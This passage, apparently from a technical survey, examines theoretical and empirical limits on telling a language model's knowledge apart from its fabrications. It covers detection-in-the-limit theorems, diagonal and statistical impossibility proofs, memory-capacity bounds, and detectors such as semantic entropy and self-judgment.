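The other half turns a detector into an identifier. True examples already eliminate every candidate world that lacks a truth, so the remaining problem is to eliminate those that contain everything in K and some falsehoods as well. To do this, we run the detector on each candidate world as though that world were a model's output set. If the candidate contains falsehoods, the detector will eventually give the verdict "outside".

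At step t, the identifier considers only the first t candidate worlds. It tests whether each one contains all the examples so far, and whether the detector currently classifies it as "inside". It then guesses the lowest-numbered world that passes both tests. Suppose K first appears as world 40 in the collection. Each of the 39 earlier worlds either lacks some truth and eventually fails the first test, or contains all of K and more and eventually fails the second. World 40 eventually passes both tests permanently. Since there are only 39 worlds to eliminate, the guess is eventually always world 40.

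The proof is correct, and the difficulty comes from requiring the detector to work for every possible model. These include, for each candidate world, a "model" whose output set is that world, and judging all of them is enough to identify the real world.

Producing true statements is much easier. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable collection of infinite languages, a program can eventually output only valid sentences that it has not yet seen. With the numbered statements, the program can output the second-lowest number that has not appeared. If statement 7 is false, then once statements 1 to 6 have appeared, 7 is the lowest missing number and the second-lowest is always a true statement. If every statement is true, any choice is true. The program can therefore keep producing new true statements in a collection where no detector can reliably judge a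 model that outputs everything.

### What labelled falsehoods add

Karbasi and colleagues then change one rule so that the adversary lists every possible statement, true or false, and labels each one correctly. With these labels, detection in the limit is possible for every countable collection.

The detector keeps a list of the statements labelled false and checks whether any of them belongs to G. It answers "inside" until it finds one, and "outside" after that. If the model outputs only truths, no statement labelled false can be in G, so every answer is correct. If G contains a falsehood, that statement will eventually appear with its label, and the detector will answer "outside" from then on.

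In the numbered example, the adversary can no longer keep the detector uncertain by withholding a statement. If statement 7 is false, the adversary must eventually list it with the label "false", which never appears if all the statements are true.

The detector in the proof doesn't need all the information the theorem gives it. It never uses the statements labelled true or the collection of candidate worlds, and it doesn't need labels for statements the model cannot output. A fact-checker who eventually checks every statement in G would be enough.

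The theorem gives only weak support to feedback-based training methods such as RLHF, although Karbasi and colleagues say their results provide "theoretical support" for them. Their detector is a lookup table, which catches a falsehood only after someone has labelled that exact statement. Developers want a detector that can learn from a few thousand labelled errors and recognize new ones, and the proof does not show that this is possible. Raters also label a finite number of responses and make mistakes. If a rater wrongly labels a true statement as false and the model can output it, this detector's verdict will be "outside" forever. Karbasi and colleagues leave open the questions of noisy labels and of how many labels a detector needs.

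Their description of negative examples as "fundamentally necessary" is also too strong. True examples alone are enough when the collection of worlds meets Angluin's condition or when the examples come in a known order. The theorem shows that in the remaining collections, more true examples cannot make up for having no other information.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, found that labelled falsehoods help in the same way with a related task, in which a program must learn from random examples to produce every unseen truth and no falsehoods. This is impossible for most collections if the program receives only true examples, but possible for every countable collection if it also receives false ones.

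### A single statement is different

People who use a language model usually want to know whether a particular answer is true, and the impossibility theorem does not apply to that question. For any one statement, a detector that sees only true examples can work in every collection of worlds. It treats the statement as false until the statement appears in the list, and as true from then on.

If the statement is true, it must eventually appear, and the verdict is correct from that point. If it is false, it never appears, and the verdict is correct from the start. The same rule works for any finite output set G. The detector gives the verdict "outside" until every statement in G has appeared, and "inside" afterwards. Detection in the limit is therefore always possible for a model that can output only 1,000 statements.

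The impossibility depends on infinite output sets. The rule is eventually right about each numbered statement. But at any given time, only finitely many of them have appeared, so the rule still treats infinitely many as false. If all the statements are true, the rule eventually corrects each of these mistakes but always has infinitely many left to correct.

This rule is of little practical use because being right eventually is a very weak guarantee. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are true, and the detector's list so far includes 600 of those 800. The rule accepts those 600 and rejects the other 400, half of which are true. A user can rely on an acceptance but learns little from a rejection, and can't tell how long it will take for the list to include the remaining true answers. If nobody ever recorded Oldenkamp's birthday, no real list will include the correct date, so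 the rule will always reject it.

With labelled examples, the reliable verdict is instead "outside". It is final because someone has found a falsehood that the model can output, while "inside" may only mean that nobody has found one yet.

Random examples do not provide a date either. Karbasi and colleagues say their results carry over to examples that come at random rather than from an adversary. For identification from random examples, Charikar and colleagues describe a sharp division. If a collection is identifiable in the limit, the chance of a wrong guess after n examples can fall exponentially:

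P(wrong guess) ≤ C e^(−cn)

If it is not identifiable, no learner can make the chance of error shrink to zero for every world and every distribution of examples. Even if it is identifiable, the constants C and c depend on how often each true statement appears, which the learner does not know. Suppose exactly one numbered statement is false, and statement 1 is true but makes up only one in a million examples. A learner who guesses that the false statement is the lowest-numbered one not yet seen will wrongly guess statement 1 until it appears, and there is a 37% chance that it will not appear in the first million random examples. Someone who does not know how rare statement 1 is cannot calculate when to trust the guess.

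Karbasi and colleagues argue that a negative result in such a simple setting is "a strong indication" that real detection is harder still. Some of their simplifications favour the detector, which has unlimited computing power and sees examples without errors. But others favour the adversary, which can present the examples in the most confusing order and choose any output set. The detector must also judge G as a whole, so a model that produces one falsehood among infinitely many truths counts the same as one that is wrong half the time.

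That last requirement fits real models badly because most of them could in principle output any text. The correct verdict is therefore "outside" for nearly every model, and a detector could return it without using any examples. G would have to exclude very unlikely responses to be informative.

An estimate of how often a model is wrong would be more useful to users and is easier to obtain. If 5% of a model's outputs are false and someone checks 100 of them at random, the chance of finding no errors is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation, in which the detector only has to decide whether the density of hallucinations is above some threshold. The adversary's strategy with the numbered statements would not defeat such a detector, because at most one statement is ever false.

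The game's lack of prompts matters less. We could treat each question and its answer as one statement, and the definitions would still work. Karbasi and colleagues expect their results to extend to prompts but leave the proof for later. A user would still need a verdict on a single answer, not on every answer the model could give.

### Several guesses, incomplete lists and contrasting pairs

Charikar and colleagues later relaxed the rules of identification by letting the learner make k guesses at each step and requiring only that one of them be right. The learner can succeed exactly when the collection can be divided into k parts that are each identifiable with a single guess. Two guesses are enough for the numbered statements. One is that all the statements are true, and the other is that only the lowest-numbered one missing from the examples so far is false. If up to two statements can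 be false, two guesses are not enough, and for some collections no fixed number of guesses is enough.

Allowing the learner several guesses about which statements are true does not make detection possible. If the model can output every statement, a guess that all of them are true gives the verdict "inside", and a guess that even one is false gives "outside". One of the guesses will eventually be right, but the learner has no way to identify it and so cannot choose between the verdicts.

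*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* gives an example in which identification is possible because certain strings, such as −1, must appear in a complete list. Omitting two strings, −1 and −2, makes identification impossible. No collection of documents contains every truth, so a statement's absence from a language model's data is weaker evidence that it is false than a string's absence from the adversary's list.

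*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces single examples with pairs of statements. Exactly one statement in each pair is true, but the learner isn't told which. Every true statement must appear in some pair, but false statements need not all appear. The paper studies identification and generation, but its positive results for identification also apply to detection, because any identifier can detect fabrications by checking the model's statements against its current guess at the set of true statements.

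With error-free data, every collection that is identifiable from pairs is also identifiable from true examples alone, even though each pair also contains a falsehood. Some collections, however, are identifiable from true examples but not from pairs. Suppose there are two candidate worlds with no truths in common, one containing a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and the other b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. A single true example shows which world is real, but the pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂}, {a₃, b₃} and so on fit both equally well, however many the learner sees.

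Pairs can be better when the data contain errors. Suppose exactly one numbered statement is false, and a list of supposedly true examples may include one mistake. The list could contain every statement and look the same whether statement 5 or statement 7 is false. A model that outputs every statement except 5 outputs no falsehoods if 5 is false, but outputs one if 7 is false. A detector given the same list in both cases must fail in one of them.

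Each correct pair must include the false statement. If that statement is 5, the correct pairs might be {5, 1}, {2, 5} and {5, 3}, and a wrong pair such as {8, 9} stands out because it lacks 5. Li and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed by counting how many pairs omit each statement. Only the wrong pairs omit 5, so its count eventually stops growing, while the count for every other statement grows without limit. This works for any finite number of wrong pairs, even if the learner does not know how many there are.

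Pairs do not solve the original example, in which the statements might all be true. Li and colleagues exclude the case where they are all true because there would be no false statement to put in a pair.

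## Three proofs that a model must sometimes be wrong

Karbasi and colleagues' theorem is about a detector, while three other results are about the model alone. Each of the three proves, on its own assumptions, that a language model must make some errors. The diagonal argument constructs a truth that the model fails to match, the statistical argument depends on facts that are rare in the training data, and the memory argument depends on limited storage. Unavoidable errors can still be easy to recognize, and neither the diagonal nor the statistical argument implies that nobody can tell such a model's knowledge from its inventions. The memory argument gives that conclusion some support, and applies even to an observer who can see inside the model.

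### A truth that contradicts every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that takes any text as input and always finishes with an output. The paper treats the truth as a function f that gives the only correct output for each input. Training updates the model on one example of f after another. The model counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, it still gets at least one input wrong.

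Their proof uses diagonalization, a method that Georg Cantor originally used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A small version has three models and three questions with numerical answers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 2 |
| Model B | 5 | **I don't know** | 3 |
| Model C | 5 | 0 | **9** |
| True answer | 5 | 0 | 10 |

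We construct the true answers by adding 1 to each number on the bold diagonal and replacing "I don't know" with 0. Model A is then wrong on question 1, Model B on question 2 and Model C on question 3.

The same construction works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program can generate the list. Each model appears on it once for every stage of training, so the argument still applies after further training. Xu and colleagues number models and stages from zero and put model i after j examples at position (i + j)(i + j + 1)/2 + j, so model 2 after one example is at position 7. They point out that all current language models belong to such a list, because the models' running time grows only polynomially with input length.

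A second theorem extends the errors to infinitely many questions. The true answer to each question must now differ from the responses of all the models down to the diagonal. The small table already meets this condition. On question 3, for example, the true answer is 10, and the models answer 2, 3 and 9. Model A is wrong on every question, Model B from question 2 on, and Model C from question 3 on. In the infinite version, each model is wrong on every question from some point on.

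The proof starts with the models and then makes up a truth to contradict them, so it does not show that any of them is wrong about the actual world. A fourth model with the answers 5, 0 and 10 would be right about everything in the table. In the infinite case, f is computable, so some program answers every question correctly, but that program is not on the list.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a stronger version, with a single truth on which every computable model errs for infinitely many inputs. The theorem therefore concerns a world in which no program can answer every question correctly, because such a program would itself be a model without errors.

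### Abstention as an error

Xu and colleagues count any output other than f's as an error, so "I don't know" is wrong unless f gives it as the correct output. By this definition, Model B's abstention is an error just as Model A's wrong number is, and a model that always abstained would hallucinate almost constantly.

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that "I don't know" differs from the true answer but is not simply a wrong one, that a question can have several correct answers, and that real inputs and outputs have a limited length. Limited length makes the number of possible questions finite, so a model with enough data and resources could store every answer. This last objection is correct but matters little in practice, because there are far too many possible inputs of even 100 tokens to list.

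Suzuki and colleagues give each input a set of acceptable outputs instead of a single correct one. Their framework can therefore accept different wordings and, where appropriate, an admission that a question has no yes-or-no answer. Their example is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets. A model could correctly say that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove it.

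If "I don't know" were acceptable for every input, a program that always gave that response would never hallucinate. The stronger theorem can therefore hold only if the ground truth rules out "I don't know" for infinitely many inputs. The diagonal argument proves that a model cannot always answer correctly, but not that it must invent an answer.

Bowen Xu still considers hallucination inevitable, for another reason. An intelligent system has to deal with situations that its past experience does not cover, and any generalization from that experience may fail. He argues that always abstaining is no solution, because nobody wants a system that only repeats what it has stored. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should be able to double 1. This is a good argument that abstaining makes a system less useful, but it does not prove that a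 model must state its uncertain generalizations as facts.

### Infinitely many errors, seldom met

Suzuki and colleagues also prove that a model can make infinitely many errors with a total probability as close to zero as we like. Suppose users ask question n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the first question comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 questions correctly makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that a user asks one of the later questions is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

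Their result requires enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. Knowing the typical lengths lets them set aside very long inputs, which are infinite in number but rare. They compare the remaining errors with those in information theory, where engineers routinely accept failures that are improbable enough. They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

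This is a convincing reply to the claim that the diagonal argument explains the errors users see, but it does not show that developers have enough data or could get it. The result assumes nothing about patterns in the true answers. Without patterns, a model cannot work out an answer missing from its data, so the data would have to cover nearly everything users are likely to ask.

Even if the errors were common, the diagonal argument would show little about whether a reader could recognize them. A model could begin every unsupported answer with the word "Guess" and never use the word otherwise. We could still construct a truth that makes some of its answers wrong, but any reader could perfectly separate its knowledge from its fabrications.

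The proof can also be applied to judges, but it doesn't show that they fail because they see only text. Xu and colleagues allow f to label statements as true or false, with "A shark is a mammal" as an example of a false one. If we list judges in place of models, the construction produces an f for which each judge gives at least one wrong verdict. The list could also include programs that read all of the model's parameters, and they would fail in the same way. The argument also concerns whether a statement is true, not whether the model had support for it.

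### From generating text to classifying it

The statistical argument estimates how many errors to expect. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published the original version in 2024, for models that take no prompts and cannot abstain. Kalai and colleagues extended it to cover prompts and abstention in 2025. Their result is about base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to imitate a large collection of text.

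"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E, and assumes that the training text contains no errors. It then defines a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are random errors. A language model can take this test without further training if we classify a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise.

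The model's error rate when it generates text then has a lower limit:

err ≥ 2 err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that it gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training text that passes the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

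The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately:

1. Each error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
2. Suppose the valid statements that the model wrongly rejects make up a share s of the training text. They make up s/2 of the test.
3. By the definition of δ, at least s − δ of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold.
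4. Each valid statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of this output. The rest, at least s − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors.
5. Adding the errors from steps 1 and 4 gives the limit.

When the model answers questions, |V| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones. If a question asks for a birthday in a fixed format, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are wrong.

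Suppose the source of the training text always gives a date for certain people, but none of them appeared in the sample that the model saw. We can compare a model that guesses evenly with one that abstains:

| | Guesses evenly among 365 dates | Always abstains |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong on Is-It-Valid | 50% | 50% |
| Valid responses ÷ wrong responses | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Miscalibration, δ | 0% | 100% |
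| Lower limit on errors | 99.5% | None |
| Actual errors | 99.7% | 0% |

Both models reject every date, so both fail on the true birthdays, which make up half the test. The guessing model cannot avoid errors in the text it generates, while the abstaining model avoids them all, but its output looks nothing like the training text, which always gives dates for these people.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training makes δ small. If too much or too little of the model's output passed the threshold, multiplying all the probabilities above it by a constant would improve the model's fit to the training text. That improvement isn't available once the model reaches a fit that no small change can improve. A small δ is only a weak form of calibration, because it compares the two shares at a single threshold.

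### Facts that appear once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. For example, a training text might mention birthdays ten times, with six mentions of Albert Einstein's, two of Marie Curie's, and one each for two little-known people. Two of the ten mentions, or 20%, are of a birthday that appears only once. Alan Turing devised a method that uses this share to estimate the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new.

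The number of once-only facts indicates how many facts the model has never seen. The model may have memorized the once-only facts themselves, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. If about 20% of the next mentions concern new people, a calibrated model has to give dates for new people about as often, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays when 20% appear exactly once in the training data.

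The proof for unseen facts resembles the two-worlds argument when both worlds produce the same training data. Training does not depend on a person's birthday if that birthday is missing from the data, so we can imagine choosing it at random afterward. The model therefore cannot do better than chance at classifying dates for that person, and the Is-It-Valid limit implies that this failure leads to errors in the text it generates.

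The exact theorem includes allowances for luck in the sample. With N training examples and a share sr that are the only ones to answer their question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For perfectly calibrated models and an sr of 20%, this guarantees an error rate of at least about 7.7% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. The 20% figure is therefore an approximation for very large collections, but a good one, because the paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate with 100 million examples would almost always be at most about 20.1%.

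In this theory, a model can also make errors because it fails to use information in the prompt. A trigram model, an early type that predicts each word from only the previous two, makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". When choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", it must therefore be wrong at least half the time over the two sentences. Similarly, over ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, could spell the word out and count one.

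In their 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are unavoidable for one-off details but not for recurring regularities such as grammar. The topic alone therefore gives a reader reason to suspect an unsupported claim about an obscure person.

### What happens when models may abstain

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their theorem implies that a model that makes no errors must be miscalibrated, like the abstaining model in the table. Later training can produce such a model because it no longer rewards the model only for imitating text. Published measurements show that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

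They blame the errors that survive these later stages largely on tests that reward guessing over abstaining. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. This explains the incentives but doesn't show how far better scoring would reduce fabrication.

Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy that would also make text more informative. Each question would state how confident the model should be before it answers, with a matching penalty for wrong answers. If the model followed this instruction, a reader could ask the same question several times with different thresholds. A model that answered at 50% and 75% but abstained at 90% would show that its confidence was between 75% and 90%. They do not claim that existing models behave this way, but their theorem does not rule it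 out.

The theorem gives no general reason to doubt a judge either. It shows that a calibrated model that is bad at telling valid statements from errors must generate errors. Reading it in reverse, as though a model that generates errors must be bad at telling them apart, is a mistake. Rearranged, the limit even guarantees some success:

err_iiv ≤ ½(err + |V|/|E| + δ)

If a model generates errors 5% of the time, δ is 1%, and the ratio is the one for birthdays, its probabilities can be used to classify at least 96.7% of the Is-It-Valid test correctly. The test uses random errors, which are probably easier to reject than the ones the model tends to produce, and it requires the model's probabilities, which a text-only judge does not have. Still, a model that makes errors can clearly also be able to recognize errors.

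Validity is also the wrong test for fabrication. As with the Yamamoto study, a judge who knows that the training data lacked the answer can label any specific answer a fabrication without knowing whether it is right.

### Storing facts in too little space

The memory argument concerns facts that the model did see. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, assume perfect data and the best possible training. They also let the model reject any claim it never saw, even a true one. Even under these conditions, a model with limited storage will confidently accept some claims it never saw.

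They model recall as a membership test. The facts are a small random set drawn from a large universe of plausible claims, and the language model has to store which claims are in the set. When it later receives a claim, it gives a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the claim is in the set. "Facts" means facts in the training data, so if the model guessed Marta Oldenkamp's birthday correctly, the date would still be a non-fact. This distinction fits the definition of fabrication better than the distinction between true and false claims does.

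Computer programs often solve membership problems with a Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. It is a row of bits, all 0 at first, with several fixed rules that each assign any item a position in the row. To store an item, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To test whether an item has been stored, the program checks whether all the bits at that item's positions are 1.

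A Bloom filter never rejects an item it has stored, but it sometimes accepts one it hasn't. Suppose a filter has ten bits and two rules, each of which assigns a claim to one bit. Storing "Oldenkamp studied in Leiden" sets bits 2 and 7, and storing "Oldenkamp worked in Delft" sets bits 4 and 9. If the rules assign "Oldenkamp studied in Utrecht" to bits 4 and 7, the filter accepts that claim even though it was never stored, because both bits are already set.

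How much storage a filter needs depends on how often it may make this mistake. If facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims, a filter that accepts every fact and 1% of non-facts needs at least

log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits per fact

In a universe of a billion claims, for example, picking out one takes about 29.9 bits of information. If we know the filter accepts that claim, only about 10 million candidates are left, and picking out one of those takes 23.3 bits. The filter must have supplied the other 6.6 bits. A standard Bloom filter needs about 9.6 bits for the same error rate, so it is not the most compact design.

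Every tenfold reduction in false acceptances requires another 3.3 bits of storage per fact. In an unlimited universe, eliminating them would require unlimited storage, unless the filter rejected everything.

### Why confident errors save space

Guo and Li generalize this result from yes-or-no verdicts to any confidence score. Let μ_K(x) be the share of facts that receive the score x, and μ_N(x) the share of non-facts that do. The storage that n facts require is approximately n times

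KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂(μ_K(x)/μ_N(x))

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The theorem takes the smallest value that any pair of distributions can have while meeting the chosen limits on error. It is exact in the limit where the number of facts grows without bound and their share of the universe shrinks to zero. For the filter above, every fact scores 1 and 1% of non-facts do, so the divergence is again 6.6 bits.

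They then work out the best scores when a score of x incurs a penalty of −ln x for a fact and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact, as in much of machine learning. An efficient model does best by giving every fact the same high score, giving most non-facts zero, and giving the remaining non-facts the same high score as the facts. It doesn't give doubtful claims a middling score, even though this penalty is severe for confident errors.

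For example, the model might give a score of 90% to all facts and to 1% of non-facts. No threshold lets a user keep the facts and discard those non-facts, because a threshold of 89% keeps both and one of 91% removes both. The share of non-facts that get the high score depends only on the storage per fact, and with 6.6 bits it is 1%.

A system that gives yes-or-no verdicts can accept fewer falsehoods by being more cautious, but it will then also reject some facts the model has seen. With 6.6 bits per fact, it could lower its false acceptances from 1% to about 0.4% by wrongly rejecting 10% of the facts.

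Guo and Li argue that even a model with billions of parameters can run out of room because only part of its capacity is available for arbitrary facts. Training methods discourage pure memorization, and language and reasoning compete for the same parameters. Retrieval avoids the problem by storing the facts in documents outside the model.

### Tests with random strings and book numbers

In their first experiment, Guo and Li trained small transformers from scratch to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters among all possible strings of that length. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. By the formula for a finite universe, storing this set without errors would take about 58 bits per string. The models had far too little memory for this, since they effectively stored close to 2 bits per parameter.

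As predicted, some strings outside the set received high scores that overlapped with those of the stored strings. The divergence between the two distributions of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the models' error rates. When the researchers gave more weight to recognizing the stored strings, the models recognized them more reliably but also accepted more strings from outside the set. Unlike in the theorem, the scores did not form two exact points, and both distributions spread out when the weight on the stored strings was low.

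In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model had to learn 10,000 random 13-digit numbers in some runs and 10,000 real ISBNs (book numbers) in others. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher prefixes, so the model could not reject them by their format.

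Over twelve runs, the divergence was 14% to 22% above the minimum, with no visible difference between random and real numbers. General training made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off.

These results are good evidence for the theory in the situation it describes, where a model scores a claim that someone else supplies and the facts have no pattern. They are weaker evidence about ordinary conversation, where the model chooses what to claim and many facts can be predicted from others. Birthdays, telephone numbers and citation details are more like the facts in the experiments than the location of a capital city is.

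### Looking inside does not remove the limit

In the optimal model, stored facts and falsely accepted claims have identical scores, so seeing the score would not help a judge tell them apart. This obstacle is different from the judge's inability to see inside the model. Per-token entropy could fail for the same reason if the model is equally certain in both cases.

Reading more of the model's internal state would not necessarily solve the problem. The theorem covers every procedure that computes a score from the claim and the stored memory, including a program that examines all the parameters. Such a program could do better than the model's own score if that score did not use all the information about the facts stored in the parameters. But it could not exceed the limit set by the total information stored unless it had another source, such as a database or its own record of the training data.

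The memory argument therefore comes closest to showing that knowledge and fabrication can be impossible to separate. Still, it proves a limit on accuracy, and that limit can be mild. For example, on an equal mix of facts and random non-facts, a judge who accepts all the facts and 1% of the non-facts is right 99.5% of the time.

Random non-facts, however, are easier to reject than the claims a model selects. Suppose a model never saw someone's birthday, tests all 365 dates and outputs one that it accepts. If each date has an independent 1% chance of false acceptance, there is a 97% chance that at least one passes, so the model will nearly always have a date to output with full confidence. Reducing that 97% to 1% would take about 15 bits per fact instead of 6.6. A judge who sees only the stated date, or only the model's confidence in it, is much less able to tell whether it is true than the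 99.5% suggests.

### An auction inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, also looks for a limit inside the model, using mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for auctions and votes. He treats the model's components, such as its attention heads, as bidders who compete to shape the answer. He sets four conditions: the components report their knowledge truthfully, the answer expresses no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant component contributes, and the answer is the best that their knowledge allows. He proves that these conditions cannot all hold when the components have independent private knowledge and compete over a fact that they all hold. He proves related results for components that give probability forecasts and disagree about the actual outcome, and for the way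 a transformer adds up its components' scores. All of these results depend on a rule for assigning confidence to components. In the transformer, dividing the model into different components changes how far the answer's confidence exceeds theirs, even though the output stays the same. Karpowicz acknowledges that a correct answer can have this excess confidence and that he has not proved that any output must be false. His theorems show that the conditions conflict under assumptions that nobody has confirmed for real models, and they place no limit on what a judge can learn from text.

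## How well text separates knowledge from fabrication in tests

Researchers have tested three ways to judge a model's reliability from its text alone: asking the model how confident it is, asking it whether its answer is right, and asking the same question many times to see if the answers agree. These methods usually beat chance, but none is close to perfect.

Most of the results below are averages over many questions, so they show how often a judge succeeds but give little information about the worst case. The tests also compare answers with the truth, not with the information the model had, so they measure how well a method finds errors, only some of which are fabrications.

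### Confidence in words

A model can state its confidence as a percentage or as a phrase. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) prompts the model to rate its confidence in an earlier answer by picking one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

Without special training, a model's stated confidence can be almost useless. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B for answers and confidence on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.54, which is slightly better than guessing, whereas the confidence of Mason and Anand's four models was worse than guessing. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 53 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B.

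Calibration is easier to improve than ranking. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models play a game that scored their stated confidence, then put a summary of their past over- or underconfidence in the prompt for new questions. This reduced average calibration error by 58% across four models and three benchmarks, without any training. But better calibration alone does not help a reader tell a model's good answers from its bad ones.

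### Asking for a verdict

To have a model judge its own answer, researchers often show it the answer, ask if it is true, and read the probability that the model gives to the word "True". Reading that probability directly takes more than text, but a reader with only the text can estimate it by asking the question many times. If the model replies "True" in 70 of 100 separate attempts, the probability is about 70%.

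A different model can also read the answer and give a verdict in words. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had six models judge 800 responses from real 2023 conversations. Human annotators had marked 251 as hallucinations. Qwen-3-32B, which had the best balance of hits and false alarms, found 65% of the hallucinations, and 63% of its warnings were correct. It was therefore right about 77% of the time, compared with 69% for a judge that accepts every response. The total variation distance between the hallucinated responses and the rest in this sample is then at least about 0.47, by the formula for the best judge's error rate.

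The human annotators did not fully agree either. F1 combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of warnings that are correct. Pairs of annotators averaged an F1 of 0.74 against each other, and Qwen-3-32B scored 0.64 against the final labels. Some of the model's apparent mistakes may therefore reflect unclear cases. The labels also cover more than fabrication, since 85 of the 251 hallucinations were responses that did not fit the user's request.

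### Asking the same question many times

If a model gives a different birthday on every attempt, it is probably guessing. But "14 June" and "the 14th of June" are the same answer, so a judge has to compare meanings instead of words. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that different wordings of one correct answer also raise per-token entropy, although they don't indicate unreliability.

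Semantic entropy is a measure that deals with this problem. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and co-authors used it to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. A text-only version works as follows:

1. Ask the question several times in separate conversations, with the program choosing tokens at random.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model can decide this.
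3. Divide the number of answers in each group by the total, to estimate the probability p of that meaning.
4. Calculate H = −Σ p ln p over the groups.

The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, each of which is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a judge asks ten times where Marta Oldenkamp studied, and nine answers are Leiden and one is Utrecht. The semantic entropy is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33 nats

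If the judge asks for a person's birthday ten times, the entropy of the answers is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when all ten dates differ and zero when they all agree.

This method recovers some of the information that a single response doesn't show. Each answer is a random draw from the model's policy, so the share of answers with a given meaning approaches that meaning's true probability as the number of answers grows. Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If a model chooses evenly among 365 dates, the true entropy is 5.90 nats, but an estimate from ten answers can't exceed 2.30. A judge can still spot the guessing without the exact figure, because all ten dates will be different 88% of the time.

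To measure semantic entropy, the judge must be able to ask the same question again, and the program must not always pick the most probable token. High semantic entropy also doesn't always indicate fabrication, since a model asked to name any Dutch town could give ten different correct answers.

### Errors that come back every time

A model that learned the wrong year for Oldenkamp's Delft Medal may answer "1988" on all ten attempts, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. A model that has no information about her birthday but always guesses 1 January also scores zero. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls such errors "stubborn" hallucinations. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama3-8B gave the same answer all ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

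Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all of 15 further attempts from errors that varied. They tested several detectors on four models and two sets of questions. Some of the detectors read the model's hidden states, which are the numbers that its layers calculate while processing text. The table gives the range of AUCs:

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
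|---|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when judging itself | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same classifier combined with one for a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

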